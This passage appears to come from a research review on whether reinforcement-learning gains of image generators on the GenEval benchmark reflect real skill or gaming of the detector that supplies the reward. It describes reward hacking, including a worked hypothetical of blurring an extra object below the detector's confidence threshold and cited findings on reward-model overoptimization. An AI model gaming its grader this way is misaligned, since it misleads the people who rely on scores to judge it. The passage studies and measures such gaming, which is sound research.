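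| Counts | fixed layouts for two, three and four objects | practice with certain numbers, without a general ability to count |
| Wording and structure | dependence on GenEval's "a photo of ..." templates | dependence on the templates, or prompts that need other skills |
| Benchmark and grader | exploitation of quirks peculiar to GenEval's detector | exploitation, or a benchmark that measures other things |

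The last two tests usually change several things at once, so a failure there is harder to interpret.

### New prompts

GenEval's official test already uses new prompts built from the training templates. Zhang and Liu also checked whether training on a prompt helps the model with that prompt. In their own small training run, they tested 50 position prompts that had occurred in training and nine that had not, all with equally familiar objects. After 78,000 training images, the model succeeded 53% of the time on both sets. Memorised prompts therefore explain almost none of the gain in that run, but a model can pass this test without having learned anything very general.

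Results for text models are similar. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) compared models trained on a benchmark's training questions with models trained directly on its test questions. Training on the test questions gave a large advantage with supervised fine-tuning but almost none with reinforcement learning, and the paper concludes that unseen questions are no longer a sufficient test of generalisation. In instruction following, short programs can check constraints on an answer, such as using a certain word at least three times, and can also supply a training reward. IFBench (2025) is a harder test, with 58 constraints that are absent from the usual benchmarks, and most models do much worse on them. The equivalent for images would be a new kind of atom, such as "behind" or "wooden", rather than just a new pair of objects.

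### New object classes

Liu and colleagues trained a model on prompts that used only 60 of GenEval's 80 object classes, then tested it on prompts built from the other 20. In *dFlowGRPO*, Wan, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) adapted Flow-GRPO to models that represent an image as discrete tokens and revise them in parallel over several steps. They ran the same kind of test on one such model, FUDOKI, which uses 576 tokens per image. The table shows GenEval scores, in percent, on the held-out classes.

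| Task | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, base | Trained | FUDOKI, base | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 96 | 100 | 74 | 76 |
| Two objects | 73 | 94 | 46 | 78 |
| Counting | 53 | 86 | 66 | 82 |
| Colours | 87 | 97 | 72 | 79 |
| Position | 26 | 84 | 32 | 71 |
| Attribute binding | 47 | 77 | 56 | 76 |
| Overall | 64 | 90 | 56 | 77 |

Both models improved on every task. A trick like drawing an animal instead of a toy bear can't explain this, because it only helps with bears. But the held-out classes were missing only from the reinforcement learning. The base models had already learned to draw most of these objects, and the detector can recognize all 80 classes. The test therefore measures whether the gain extends to other familiar objects.

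Part of the gain did not carry over to the held-out classes. Liu and colleagues' main model, trained on all 80 classes, rose from 24% to 99% on position. The model trained on 60 classes started from about the same level and reached 84%. Their overall scores rose by 32 and 26 points, respectively, so roughly four fifths of the gain carried over. The comparison is approximate because the two tests used different prompts.

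The FUDOKI result is a little odd because the trained model still fails on about a quarter of single-object prompts but does slightly better when the prompt names two objects. Wan and colleagues don't explain this. They also generated all the images without guidance, which lowers the base model's score on the official prompts from 77% to 61%. Some of the 21-point rise may therefore be improvement that guidance would have provided.

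### What the model learns first

The released models show only where training ended, so Zhang and Liu trained their own models on a single GPU to see in what order the gains appear. They used the same base model and reward as Liu and colleagues, but with smaller groups of eight images and prompts limited to 60 object classes.

One run covered all the tasks and used 14,000 images. The success rate rose from 51% to 56% on official prompts outside its training set, and from 46% to 53% on prompts with only held-out objects. About 97% of this gain came from prompts that the base model had solved at least once in 32 tries. On prompts that the base model had never solved, the trained model succeeded about 2% of the time. Generating one image with the trained model was at most as effective as generating two with the base model.

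A second run used only position prompts and continued to 95,000 images. The table compares test prompts in which both objects had appeared in training with prompts in which both had been held out. "Unsolved" prompts are those the base model failed in all 32 tries, and they include 13 with objects seen in training and 17 with held-out objects.

| Training images | Practised objects, all prompts | Held-out objects, all prompts | Practised objects, unsolved prompts | Held-out objects, unsolved prompts |
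|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| 26,000 | 24% | 25% | 3% | 4% |
| 44,000 | 30% | 25% | 14% | 6% |
| 64,000 | 40% | 31% | 23% | 9% |
| 78,000 | 53% | 40% | 45% | 14% |
| 95,000 | 54% | 42% | 41% | 13% |

After 26,000 images, the success rate had risen by seven or eight points in both groups, but it had barely changed on the unsolved prompts. Even the 3% and 4% rates on those prompts may not reflect improvement, because a prompt with a true success rate of a few percent can easily fail 32 times in a row. So far, the run had consisted almost entirely of sharpening. Someone watching only the score might have concluded from its steady rise that the model was learning to place objects.

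This is why Zhang and Liu write that an early rise in reward is no evidence that a model is acquiring a skill. Partial credit alone can raise the reward, but the table counts only fully correct images, so the warning also applies to the success rate. The warning covers only early gains. Later in the same run, with the same reward, the model began to solve prompts the base model had not solved.

These later gains came mostly on practised objects. At 78,000 images, the success rate on unsolved prompts was 45% when both objects had appeared in training and 14% when neither had. It was only 11% for prompts with one practised and one held-out object, so a single held-out object was enough to keep success low. Zhang and Liu tested the gap between the 13 prompts with only practised objects and the 33 with at least one held-out object by shuffling prompts between the two groups at random. A gap as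 large as the real one appeared less than once in 10,000 shuffles. The released model, which trained on all 80 classes, succeeds on 84% of images for the same 33 prompts, so the held-out objects aren't much harder in themselves.

Practised objects improved about three times as much as the others. Neither a general rule for "left of" nor a general habit that suits the detector, such as using plain backgrounds, can fully explain this difference, because either should have helped all objects about equally. The model may have learned to place particular objects, or to draw them in ways that the detector finds more easily. The success rates don't distinguish between these two explanations.

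The exact figures are uncertain because they come from one training run and few prompts. The last 17,000 images improved neither group, and Zhang and Liu don't know why. The model that Liu and colleagues trained on 60 classes reached 84% on position with held-out objects, about twice the final rate in this run. That suggests that what a model learns, whether the skill or the trick, spreads to other objects under a fuller training setup.

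### New counts

Liu and colleagues also trained a model to draw two, three or four objects and tested it on prompts for five or six. Training raised its score from 13% to 48%. A model that had learned only fixed layouts for two to four objects should have done poorly, because an image with four giraffes fails when the prompt asks for five. But what the model learned about number is only partly general, since more than half of its images still failed, while the main model failed on only about 5% of the official counting prompts.

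The whole rise probably didn't come from the detector recognising correct images more easily. After training, 48% of images passed. If the share of correct images had stayed the same, then, leaving false acceptances aside, at least 48% would have been correct before training too. Only 13% passed then, so the grader would have been failing almost three quarters of the correct images. Estimates for GenEval as a whole put false rejections at about a fifth of correct images. The rate is probably higher for crowded scenes, where the detector may merge boxes, but nearly three quarters seems too high.

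### Tricks that transfer

The same type of detector graded all of these tests and supplied the reward, so a model could also pass them with a trick that works on the detector in general. Suppose a model often draws one animal too many. In training, it learns to make the extra animal small and blurred, so that the detector's confidence in it falls to 0.85, and the counting rule ignores everything below 0.9. An image with six zebras would then be marked correct for "a photo of five zebras", even if zebras and the number five had never occurred in training.

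Suppose 40% of the images are correct, and the grader passes 75% of the correct images and 10% of the wrong ones. The score is then 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.10, or 36%. If the blurring trick raises the pass rate for wrong images to 60%, the score rises to 66%, although still only 40% of the images are correct. The rise would be about the same for practised and held-out classes, because the confidence threshold is the same for every class.

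Human labels show no sign that the model learned its grader rather than the skill in the central case, where the grader's false acceptances became slightly rarer. But the held-out tests alone could not have ruled this out, and neither could new prompts from another benchmark if the same grader marked the images.

### A benchmark with its own graders

T2I-CompBench++ comes closer to an independent test. Its prompts are short, like GenEval's, but they cover more kinds of objects and relations, and it has its own graders. Liu and colleagues tested their main model on it without further training, and Wan and colleagues did the same with a FUDOKI model trained on GenEval's reward. Unlike GenEval's scores, its scores are not simply the share of correct images, though they also run from 0 to 1.

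| Category | Grader | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, base | Trained | FUDOKI, base | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | question answering | 0.799 | 0.838 | 0.464 | 0.553 |
| Shape | question answering | 0.567 | 0.613 | 0.349 | 0.394 |
| Texture | question answering | 0.734 | 0.724 | 0.430 | 0.507 |
| 2D position | object detector | 0.285 | 0.545 | 0.103 | 0.279 |
| 3D position | object detector and depth estimate | 0.374 | 0.447 | 0.216 | 0.307 |
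| Numeracy | object detector | 0.593 | 0.675 | 0.378 | 0.437 |
| Other relations | CLIP | 0.315 | 0.320 | 0.285 | 0.292 |

For colour, shape and texture, the grader is BLIP, a model that answers questions about images. For the prompt "a green bench and a red car", BLIP answers a separate question about each object, and the benchmark multiplies the probabilities of "yes". For relations such as "holding" or "looking at", CLIP scores how well the whole image fits the prompt. *UniGenBench++* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the grading of position and number as detection-based, as in GenEval. For position in depth, such as "behind", the grader also needs an estimate of how far away each object is.

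The question-answering grader is the one most independent of GenEval's own grader. It doesn't need boxes or confidence thresholds, so exploiting those would bring no direct benefit on this test. CLIP is less independent because GenEval also uses it to identify colours, although in a different way.

The detector, UniDet, is a separate model but only partly independent, because one of the photograph collections it was trained on is COCO, the source of GenEval's object classes. Its position rule also resembles GenEval's, and likewise favours objects drawn well apart. One object counts as left of another if its centre is farther left, the centres are farther apart horizontally than vertically, and the boxes share less than a tenth of the total area they cover.

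Two graders can share an error, as the suitcase under a table shows. Suppose the table's box is 400 pixels wide and 300 high. If a large suitcase between the legs is 250 pixels wide and 190 high, the overlap is 40% of the two boxes' combined area, and one grader deducts credit. If the suitcase is only 120 by 70 pixels, the overlap is 7% and it loses no credit. GenEval's rule also failed the large suitcase and passed the small one, although both were under the table. A model that learned to avoid layouts like the first would gain on both benchmarks.

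Even so, the rise in 2D position from 0.285 to 0.545 is good evidence of a real gain. When the base model draws both objects for a "left of" or "right of" prompt, it arranges them correctly only 21% of the time, according to GenEval. Any competent detector should pick up a bench that is clearly on the wrong side of a bear, and the second detector wasn't used in training. Some of the rise could still come from easier recognition, since both detectors probably do better with whole, separate objects.

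The gains in colour and number are much smaller on T2I-CompBench++ than on GenEval. Attribute binding on GenEval rose from 52% to 86%, but the colour score on T2I-CompBench++ rose by only 0.04, even though its prompts also tend to ask for two coloured objects. The two benchmarks are scored differently, and the base model had less room to improve on T2I-CompBench++ because it already scored 0.80. Even so, the trained model closed only about a fifth of the remaining distance to a perfect score, compared with about 70% on GenEval. This would be expected if part of the gain in attribute binding came from images that suit GenEval's grader, though a difference between the prompts could have the same effect.

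Numeracy rose by 0.08, compared with 45 points for counting on GenEval, even though a detector scores the images in both tests. So the type of grader can't be the only reason for smaller gains. The numeracy prompts go beyond the two to four objects of one type used in training.

Liu and colleagues present these results as strong generalisation, because the objects and relations differ substantially from those in training. Wan and colleagues are more cautious about their own results, attributing the gains to the similarity between GenEval's prompts and some of the benchmark's categories, such as colour, position and numeracy. Both can be right, since a new object in a familiar type of request is still a limited test of transfer. Similarity doesn't easily explain why FUDOKI also improved on texture, which GenEval never tests. Training may again have made up for FUDOKI's missing guidance. Stable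 Diffusion, which had guidance, got slightly worse on texture.

### Longer prompts and broader benchmarks

Gains on GenEval can disappear when the prompts don't resemble GenEval's. Wan and colleagues also tested FUDOKI on DPG-Bench, which uses long, detailed descriptions. Its overall score was 77.95 before training on GenEval's reward and 77.86 after. The researchers suggest that DPG-Bench's prompts are too long and complex for the training to help.

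That seems more plausible than damage from exploiting the detector. Scores fell in some DPG-Bench categories, including relations (from 90.95 to 89.48) and a mixed category called "other" (from 72.40 to 68.00). But these categories fell by similar amounts in a second model that Wan and colleagues trained on PickScore, which doesn't use a detector. The base model also had little room to improve on relations.

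Other training runs gave better results on broad benchmarks. In *Curriculum Group Policy Optimization*, Li, Zang and colleagues (2026) changed Flow-GRPO to sample prompts more often when their images vary widely in reward. Their model scored 96% on GenEval, and they also report improvements on T2I-CompBench++ and DPG-Bench. *OmniGen2* (2025), which scored 95% on GenEval, reports gains over its base model on OneIG-Bench, a test of general image generation, and on Emu-Edit, a test of image editing. However, its reinforcement learning also included image editing and a third task, so it is unclear how much the GenEval stage contributed.

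A real gain in composition can also look small on a broad benchmark, partly because the benchmark also tests other skills. Wang and colleagues' UniGenBench++, for example, includes style, world knowledge and actions. Training on GenEval's reward doesn't target these, so even a perfect ability to count and place objects would have a limited effect on the average score.

The scoring can also make gains look smaller. *Rewriting Without a Rewriter* (Abdulrahman, Poupart and Kothawade, 2026) uses a model that answers questions about images to score each image by the share of the prompt's requirements it meets. If an image shows a bench and a bear in the wrong arrangement, it already meets two of the three requirements. Correcting the arrangement adds a third of the credit, whereas on GenEval it turns a failure into a full success.

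Even having a large language model add detail to every prompt, a common remedy, raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's average on this scale only from 69.3% to 72.1% across eight benchmarks whose prompts just need more detail. When a gain shrinks on a broad benchmark, the score alone can't show how much of the difference from GenEval comes from the grader and how much from the prompts, because both changed.

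## Rescoring the same images with a different grader

Researchers can separate the effect of the grader from that of the prompts by scoring the same images with different graders. They generate images with the base model and the trained model, score both sets with the detector that supplied the reward, then score them again with a grader that was not used in training.

If training had only taught the model to suit the first grader, the second grader's score should hardly move. If the images really improved, its score should rise, though by less than the true gain. Suppose the second grader passes 90% of matching images and 10% of non-matching ones, whichever model made them. When the share of matching images rises from 60% to 85%, its score rises from 58% to 78%. In general,

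rise in the second score = (a′ − b′) × rise in p

where a′ and b′ are the second grader's pass rates for matching and non-matching images. Here a real gain of 25 points shows up as 20, so a somewhat smaller gain under the second grader isn't evidence of exploitation.

The formula assumes that a′ and b′ are the same for both models, but they may differ. Whole, well-separated objects on a plain background are probably easier for most graders to judge. If that style raised a′ from 90% to 95% while p stayed at 60%, the second score would rise by three points with no gain in skill.

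Bhatnagar already applied this method to the central model, using two other graders to compare its samples with the base model's. The trained model kept a large lead, so the gain isn't specific to the detector, although the other graders may share some of the detector's errors.

### When the reward rises and an independent score falls

Repeating the comparison throughout training shows when the two scores part. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied this in language models. A fixed "gold-standard" reward model stood in for people. They trained other reward models, the proxies, on its labels, then trained a language model to score well with a proxy. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the gold score with

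gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model has moved from its starting point. The constants α and β depend on the proxy, including its size. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold score peaks at 1.36 when d is about 2.7, and is back to zero when d is about 7.4. As *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) recounts, later work found the same rise and fall in training that uses preference data directly, without a reward model.

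In this setup, a KL penalty allowed a higher proxy score at a given distance from the starting model but did not measurably improve the gold score. Liu and colleagues found that their penalty preserved image quality, but they compared models at equal reward, not equal distance, so the two results don't conflict.

Similar curves have since appeared for image models. In *Flow-DPPO*, Ping, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained the image model FLUX.2-klein with the grader from the GenEval 2 benchmark as its only reward. On prompts from another collection, they tracked a CLIP score and two models of human preference, PickScore and HPS. All three scores rose at first, then fell as training continued. Because the prompts changed along with the grader, the fall could reflect lost ability on other kinds of requests as well as exploitation of the GenEval 2 grader.

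Hong and colleagues tracked VQAScore, an independent score computed by asking a vision-language model whether the image shows the prompt. VQAScore had no consistent upward trend while Janus-Pro's reward from Grounding DINO rose. This casts doubt on the gain in that run, but it is weaker evidence about the central case, where the model, the detector and the training method were all different.

An independent score can also keep rising while the model gets worse in ways the score doesn't measure. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) reports training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval with a method called RAM. On GenEval's prompts, the model's ImageReward score rose from 0.84 to 1.12 within 30 steps and later to about 1.2, while a measure of variety fell from 0.30 to 0.18 and then to about 0.16. ImageReward scores each image separately,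 so it can't detect that the images for a prompt have become alike. For this reason, the paper does not use such scores to measure reward hacking.

Scores from preference models, which GRPO-Guard also combines into its quality score, are weak evidence about composition. A useful second grader for GenEval has to check the objects, counts, colors and positions that each prompt specifies.

### Boxes or questions

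The closest replacement for the original grader is another object detector. *EPIC* uses SAM 3, a newer model that outlines whatever objects a piece of text names, so it isn't limited to COCO's 80 classes. EPIC's checking program merges two detections of the same object if their overlap covers at least 85% of the smaller one's area. That should remove many of the stray boxes that led Ghosh and colleagues to raise their threshold for counting.

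The program still misses many requirements that images meet. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol audited 1,000 of the program's decisions about single requirements, such as a count or a position. When the program marked a requirement as met, it was right 92% of the time, but it recognised only 62% of the requirements that the images met. For positions, the figures were 94% and 58%. Part of the shortfall comes from a cautious design that treats "uncertain" as a failure, but a newer detector doesn't by itself eliminate false rejections.

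The other approach is to ask a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and answers in text. Three methods do this in different ways:

- VQAScore asks one question, whether the image shows the whole prompt. The score is the probability that the model assigns to "Yes".
- TIFA has a language model turn the prompt into several questions with expected answers. The score is the share that the vision-language model answers as expected.
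- Soft-TIFA, which Kamath and colleagues introduced for GenEval 2, asks one question per atom and averages the probabilities of the expected answers. The questions come from templates, so none of the atoms is left out.

Soft-TIFA has two versions. The arithmetic mean estimates how many of the prompt's atoms the image matches, and the geometric mean is meant to reflect whether the image matches the whole prompt.

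For example, "three pink pigs" has three atoms: the object, the colour and the count. Suppose the image shows four pink pigs, one of them mostly hidden behind another. The model gives a probability of 0.98 to pigs, 0.95 to pink and 0.40 to three, and it rates four as the most likely count. In a second image the fourth pig is fully visible, and the probability of three drops to 0.01.

| Score | Calculation for the first image | First image | Second image |
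|---|---|---|---|
| TIFA | 2 of 3 answers as expected | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Soft-TIFA, arithmetic mean | (0.98 + 0.95 + 0.40) / 3 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Soft-TIFA, geometric mean | (0.98 × 0.95 × 0.40)^(1/3) | 0.72 | 0.21 |

TIFA can't distinguish a doubtful count from a clearly wrong one. The geometric mean drops sharply when any atom is clearly wrong, much as a person would reject the whole image. VQAScore can't be calculated from these numbers because it depends on the model's answer to a single question about all three atoms.

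If the three answers were independent, the chance that the first image is correct would be their product, 0.37, rather than their geometric mean, 0.72. This probably helps explain why average scores are higher than the share of images people accept. On GenEval 2, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scored 44.6, while people accepted 31.0% of its images. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large scored 22.8, while people accepted 14.3%. A ten-point rise in this score therefore doesn't mean that ten more images in every hundred are correct.

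### Agreement with people

GenEval 2 has 800 template prompts with three to ten atoms each. Kamath and colleagues collected human labels for images from eight models and measured each grader's agreement with those labels by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct image scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose two correct images score 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.2. The correct image scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, all except 0.6 and 0.7, so the AUROC is 75%. Guessing would give 50%.

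With Qwen3-VL-8B as the base model, TIFA reached 91.6%, VQAScore 92.4%, and Soft-TIFA 93.0% with the arithmetic mean and 94.5% with the geometric mean. So VQAScore puts about one pair in 13 in the wrong order, and Soft-TIFA with the geometric mean about one in 18. A larger or better-known model doesn't necessarily help, since VQAScore with GPT-4o reached only 91.2%.

These percentages probably overstate how well the graders would compare a base model with a trained one on the same prompts. People accepted hardly any images for the longest prompts, so a grader that just gave longer prompts lower scores would do much better than chance. AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores, so it would not change if a grader scored every image too high by the same amount.

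Which grader agrees best with people also depends on the set of images. *DynEval* (Marjit, Baiju and colleagues, 2026) compared graders with human ratings by rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. On images made from GenEval prompts, GenEval's own grader reached 0.48, VQAScore 0.51 and GenEval 2's grader 0.60. On GenAI-Bench, another set of rated images, VQAScore did better than GenEval 2's grader, with 0.55 against 0.48.

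### Rechecking the failures with GPT-5.5

*EPIC* (May 2026) partly runs this test by rechecking images with GPT-5.5. Its method generates an image, checks it and tries again if a requirement seems unmet. GenEval failed 227 of the resulting images, and GPT-5.5 accepted 190 of those. The table breaks down both counts by task.

| Task | Failed by GenEval | Accepted by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute binding | 90 | 75 |
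| Colours | 41 | 29 |
| Counting | 41 | 35 |
| Position | 36 | 32 |
| Two objects | 16 | 16 |
| Single object | 3 | 3 |

In one case, the prompt was for a blue carrot, and the detector found no carrot. In another, the detector counted two apples in an image that GPT-5.5 accepted as showing three.

A fairly good grader can have an error rate of 84% among the images it fails. GenEval passed the other 1,985 images. If those were all correct and GPT-5.5 was right about the rest, 2,175 images were correct and GenEval passed 91% of them. The error rate among the failures is so high because very few of the images were wrong.

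The check has little bearing on whether reinforcement learning exploits the detector. The images came from a method that steers generation without training. EPIC's program had also screened images for whether they met the prompt, which makes GenEval's remaining rejections more likely to be mistaken. Most importantly, GPT-5.5 rechecked only the failures. This can only raise a score, because it cannot find images that GenEval wrongly accepted. A fair test of a jump in score would recheck passes and failures from both the base model and the trained model.

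### A second grader from another model family

Li, Chen and colleagues (November 2026) rescored complete sets of images in *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite*. In their method, Qwen3-VL-32B examines a failed image, such as one with three monkeys when the prompt specified four, and writes two versions of a fuller description, one with four monkeys and one with three. The image model learns from the difference between its own predictions for the two versions.

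GenEval 2's usual grader, Qwen3-VL-8B, is a smaller model from the same family as the model that guided the training, so it might share that model's errors. The researchers therefore added a grader from another family, InternVL3.5-38B, and also tested on GenEval, which grades with a detector.

| Image model | GenEval 2, Qwen3-VL | GenEval 2, InternVL3.5 | GenEval, detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 33.9 → 45.3 | 50.4 → 59.2 | 73.9 → 77.3 |
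| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 19.6 → 30.7 | 35.4 → 47.9 | 67.3 → 74.1 |
| FLUX.2-klein | 23.5 → 25.4 | 40.9 → 43.9 | 76.4 → 77.5 |

InternVL3.5 scores the untrained models about 16 points higher than Qwen3-VL does, so a score from one grader can't be meaningfully compared with a score from the other. The gains from training differ much less between the graders. Under InternVL3.5, the gain is smaller for Qwen-Image and slightly larger for the other two models. If the training had mainly exploited errors peculiar to the Qwen family, all three gains should have shrunk. The detector's scores also rose, but they come from different prompts.

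### Errors that graders share

Agreement between two graders is weaker evidence if they tend to make the same mistakes. Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of clean and defective images, and two different graders often missed the defects. A vision-language model fine-tuned to judge the match with the prompt gave both images the same score in 149 pairs, slightly more often than the detector Grounding DINO did. Using that model to check the detector's scores would rarely expose a warped bird or a racket with a bent frame.

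Graders that check only the requested atoms also miss whatever the model adds. In one experiment, Li and colleagues told Qwen3-VL-32B to include warm sunset light in every description. After training with older methods that used the full descriptions, more than 80% of test images contained sunsets. With one of these methods, Qwen-Image's GenEval 2 score still rose from 31.8 to 37.6. Rescoring the images with a different vision-language model but the same questions wouldn't reveal the problem, because none of the questions covers whether the sunset belongs there.

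Marjit and colleagues built their own grader by training small Qwen3-VL models on the output of a much larger one. It may agree with GenEval 2's grader partly because both come from the same model family, which is another reason for caution.

Graders also become less accurate on images from newer models, as GenEval's detector did. Kamath and colleagues tested VQAScore with vision-language models from August 2024, January 2025 and September 2025. Each model's scores agreed well with human judgments on images from generators released before it, and less well on images from later ones. Soft-TIFA lost less accuracy, possibly because a question about one atom is easier to answer when the kind of image is unfamiliar. Kamath and colleagues caution that Soft-TIFA could still drift over a longer period.

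### When the second grader becomes the reward

A grader is an independent check only on models that haven't trained on it. In June 2026, Ping and colleagues used GenEval 2 as a reward, training on 20,000 prompts from the benchmark's templates and testing on its 800 official prompts. Their method follows Flow-GRPO but limits each update by the exact KL divergence between the old and new models instead of the noisy probability ratio. In the runs that combined GenEval 2 with other rewards, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score rose from 12.4 to as high as 51.6, and FLUX.2-klein's rose from 25.4 to as high as 57.7.

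These jumps raise the same questions as the one from 63% to 95% on GenEval, since the new prompts were scored by the same grader as before. Some of the rise may also come from a low starting point, since Li and colleagues measured 19.6 for the same Stable Diffusion model on half of the official prompts. If Ping and colleagues report the usual geometric-mean score, their small trained model beats the 44.6 that Kamath and colleagues reported for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. As with GPT-4o on GenEval, that doesn't establish which model follows prompts better.

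High agreement with people on a fixed set of examples doesn't guarantee that a grader will work well as a training reward. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained language models to write stories that a grader preferred, then rated the results with a larger, separate grader. Graders that reasoned before answering were more accurate on a fixed set of story pairs than graders that answered directly. But in seven of eight matched settings, the model trained with the direct grader reached a higher peak rating. In one run with a reasoning grader, the separate grader's rating peaked at 803 and then fell to about 500.

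We therefore can't infer much from Soft-TIFA's 94.5% about how it will behave when a model is trained against it. Its counting questions may be vulnerable to the trick that Black and colleagues saw, in which an image model wrote the number into the picture. Soft-TIFA is still an outside check on the central model, which Liu and colleagues trained before GenEval 2 existed. Checking the models that Ping and colleagues trained would require another grader.

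## Human audits

Comparing one grader with another can't show which is right, because the standard for a match is whether people would accept the image. The largest human check of GenEval, an audit that Kamath and colleagues published in December 2025, found that the detector is now too strict with good models.

### The 2025 audit of GenEval

The audit covers eight models released between 2022 and 2025. Each model generated one image for each of the 553 prompts. Six also generated a second set from rewritten prompts, which expand a request like "a photo of two backpacks" into a paragraph of description. This gave 14 sets, or 7,742 images. Three annotators marked each image, giving 23,226 annotations, and a majority vote decided each image's result.

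The annotators judged quality separately from the match with the prompt. In one example from their instructions, an image for "two dogs" shows a dog with two faces, which matches the prompt but fails on quality. Their rules on position are looser than the grader's. An object counts as above another if it is higher in the picture or higher in the scene, so a book lying on a laptop would pass. A partly hidden object counts if the annotator can identify it without doubt.

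The table shows the percentage of images that the grader and the annotators accepted.

| Model | Grader | People | Grader, rewritten prompts | People, rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | | |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 | | |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | 79.2 | 85.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 82.5 | 92.8 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 79.6 | 95.3 |
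| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | 86.1 | 95.1 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 87.2 | 94.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 96.7 |

The grader's and annotators' scores differ by about three points or less for the two oldest models, but by 17.7 points for Gemini. That gap is enough to change the ranking, because the grader scores Bagel above Gemini while the annotators score Gemini more than five points above Bagel.

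Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift. Newer models produce images that look less and less like the detector's training photographs. When Bagel drew a toothbrush floating above a bus, as requested, the detector labelled the toothbrush a bird. In COCO, toothbrushes tend to be in bathrooms or people's hands, and birds tend to be in the sky. *Echo-4o* (2025), which proposes a harder version of GenEval, reports that the grader often marks correct pictures of a green hotdog as wrong.

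However, the gap would have widened even if the grader's error rates had never changed, because a better model makes more correct images that can be wrongly rejected and fewer incorrect ones that can be wrongly accepted. A grader that always passed 80% of matching images and 19% of the others would score Stable Diffusion 2.1 at 45% and Gemini at 76%, almost exactly as in the table. The same rates would put Bagel and Qwen-Image about six points below their actual scores, so the error rates differ between models but don't simply get worse over time.

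The human baseline also varies between studies. In the 2023 validation study, annotators accepted 57% of Stable Diffusion 2.1's images on a sample of 100 prompts, compared with 42.5% here on all of them. The choice of prompts and the instructions may together explain the difference. The evidence that the grader is too strict with good models is therefore stronger than the evidence that it has become stricter.

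A second team, Guimarães and Perona (2026), collected three votes per image on GenEval prompts in *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Progressive Seed Pruning*. People accepted 78.7% of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large's images, and the grader accepted 71.3%. The gap for this model was 7.4 points in both studies.

### What the gap means for a trained model

The grader failed 24.6% of Gemini's images from the original prompts, but people judged only 6.9% of all those images wrong. Even if the grader failed every wrong image, 72% of the images it failed were correct. These figures imply that it passed between 74% and 81% of Gemini's correct images, depending on how many wrong ones it also passed.

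Two models in the audit suggest how much a model might gain just by drawing in a form the detector accepts. People accepted 92.4% of Qwen-Image's pictures and 93.1% of Gemini's, but the grader scored Qwen-Image six points higher. False acceptances could explain this gap only if the grader had passed nearly all of Qwen-Image's few wrong images. More likely, Qwen-Image draws in a way that suits the detector better.

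Rewriting the prompts also raised the grader's score more than the human score on two of the six models. Gemini gained 6.7 points with the grader and 3.6 with people, and Qwen-Image gained 5.8 and 2.4. One rewritten prompt, for a green bus and a purple microwave, places the objects "without overlap" and asks for a photographic style, which should help a detector. On the other four models, however, the human score rose more than the grader's.

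Some developers aim for this effect openly. *Lens* (2026), a report on a text-to-image model, prints the instructions for its prompt rewriter. The rewriter must produce prompts that the model can render "in a way that GenEval can verify", and the instructions list what the benchmark rewards. The rewriter still has to keep every object, count, colour and position, so this isn't cheating on the content, but the resulting score partly measures presentation.

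Human labels can reveal whether a gain includes an effect of this kind. A grader with fixed error rates can't exaggerate a gain, so if the gain is larger by the grader's scores than by human labels, the grader's error rates have probably changed. Guimarães and Perona's data are consistent with this. Their method starts from many noise patterns and discards the less promising ones partway, using ImageReward and not the detector to choose. The table compares their gains with the lead that Bhatnagar measured for the central model over the best of 16 base images.

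| Comparison | Gain according to the grader | Gain according to people |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, with selection by ImageReward | 14.0 | 19.3 |
| Stable Diffusion XL, with selection by ImageReward | 11.6 | 18.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, with selection by ImageReward | 3.4 | 5.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, trained against the detector | 10.8 | 5.5 |

Human judgments showed a larger gain than the grader's scores where the detector had no influence, but a smaller gain for the model trained against the detector. We would expect this if training had made correct images easier to detect. The human figure in the last row is rough because there was only one image per model for each of 398 prompts. Its margin of error is about six points, or somewhat less if the two models tend to succeed on the same prompts.

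### Have people audited models trained against the detector?

None of the eight models in the 2025 audit is known to have trained on GenEval's detector. Five of them came out by 2024, before Flow-GRPO. Google has not published how it trained Gemini's image model.

It is unclear whether the audited version of Qwen-Image was trained against a detector. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes training the model first on pairs of images that annotators had marked as best and worst, then with a method based on Flow-GRPO. Its description of that method doesn't name the reward. The report lists GenEval scores of 87% for Qwen-Image and 91% for a separate reinforcement-learning version, with the position score rising from 76% to 87%. The audited model scored 87.2% with rewritten prompts, so it was probably the first version. If so, the audit doesn't show how people would mark images from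 a model trained against a detector.

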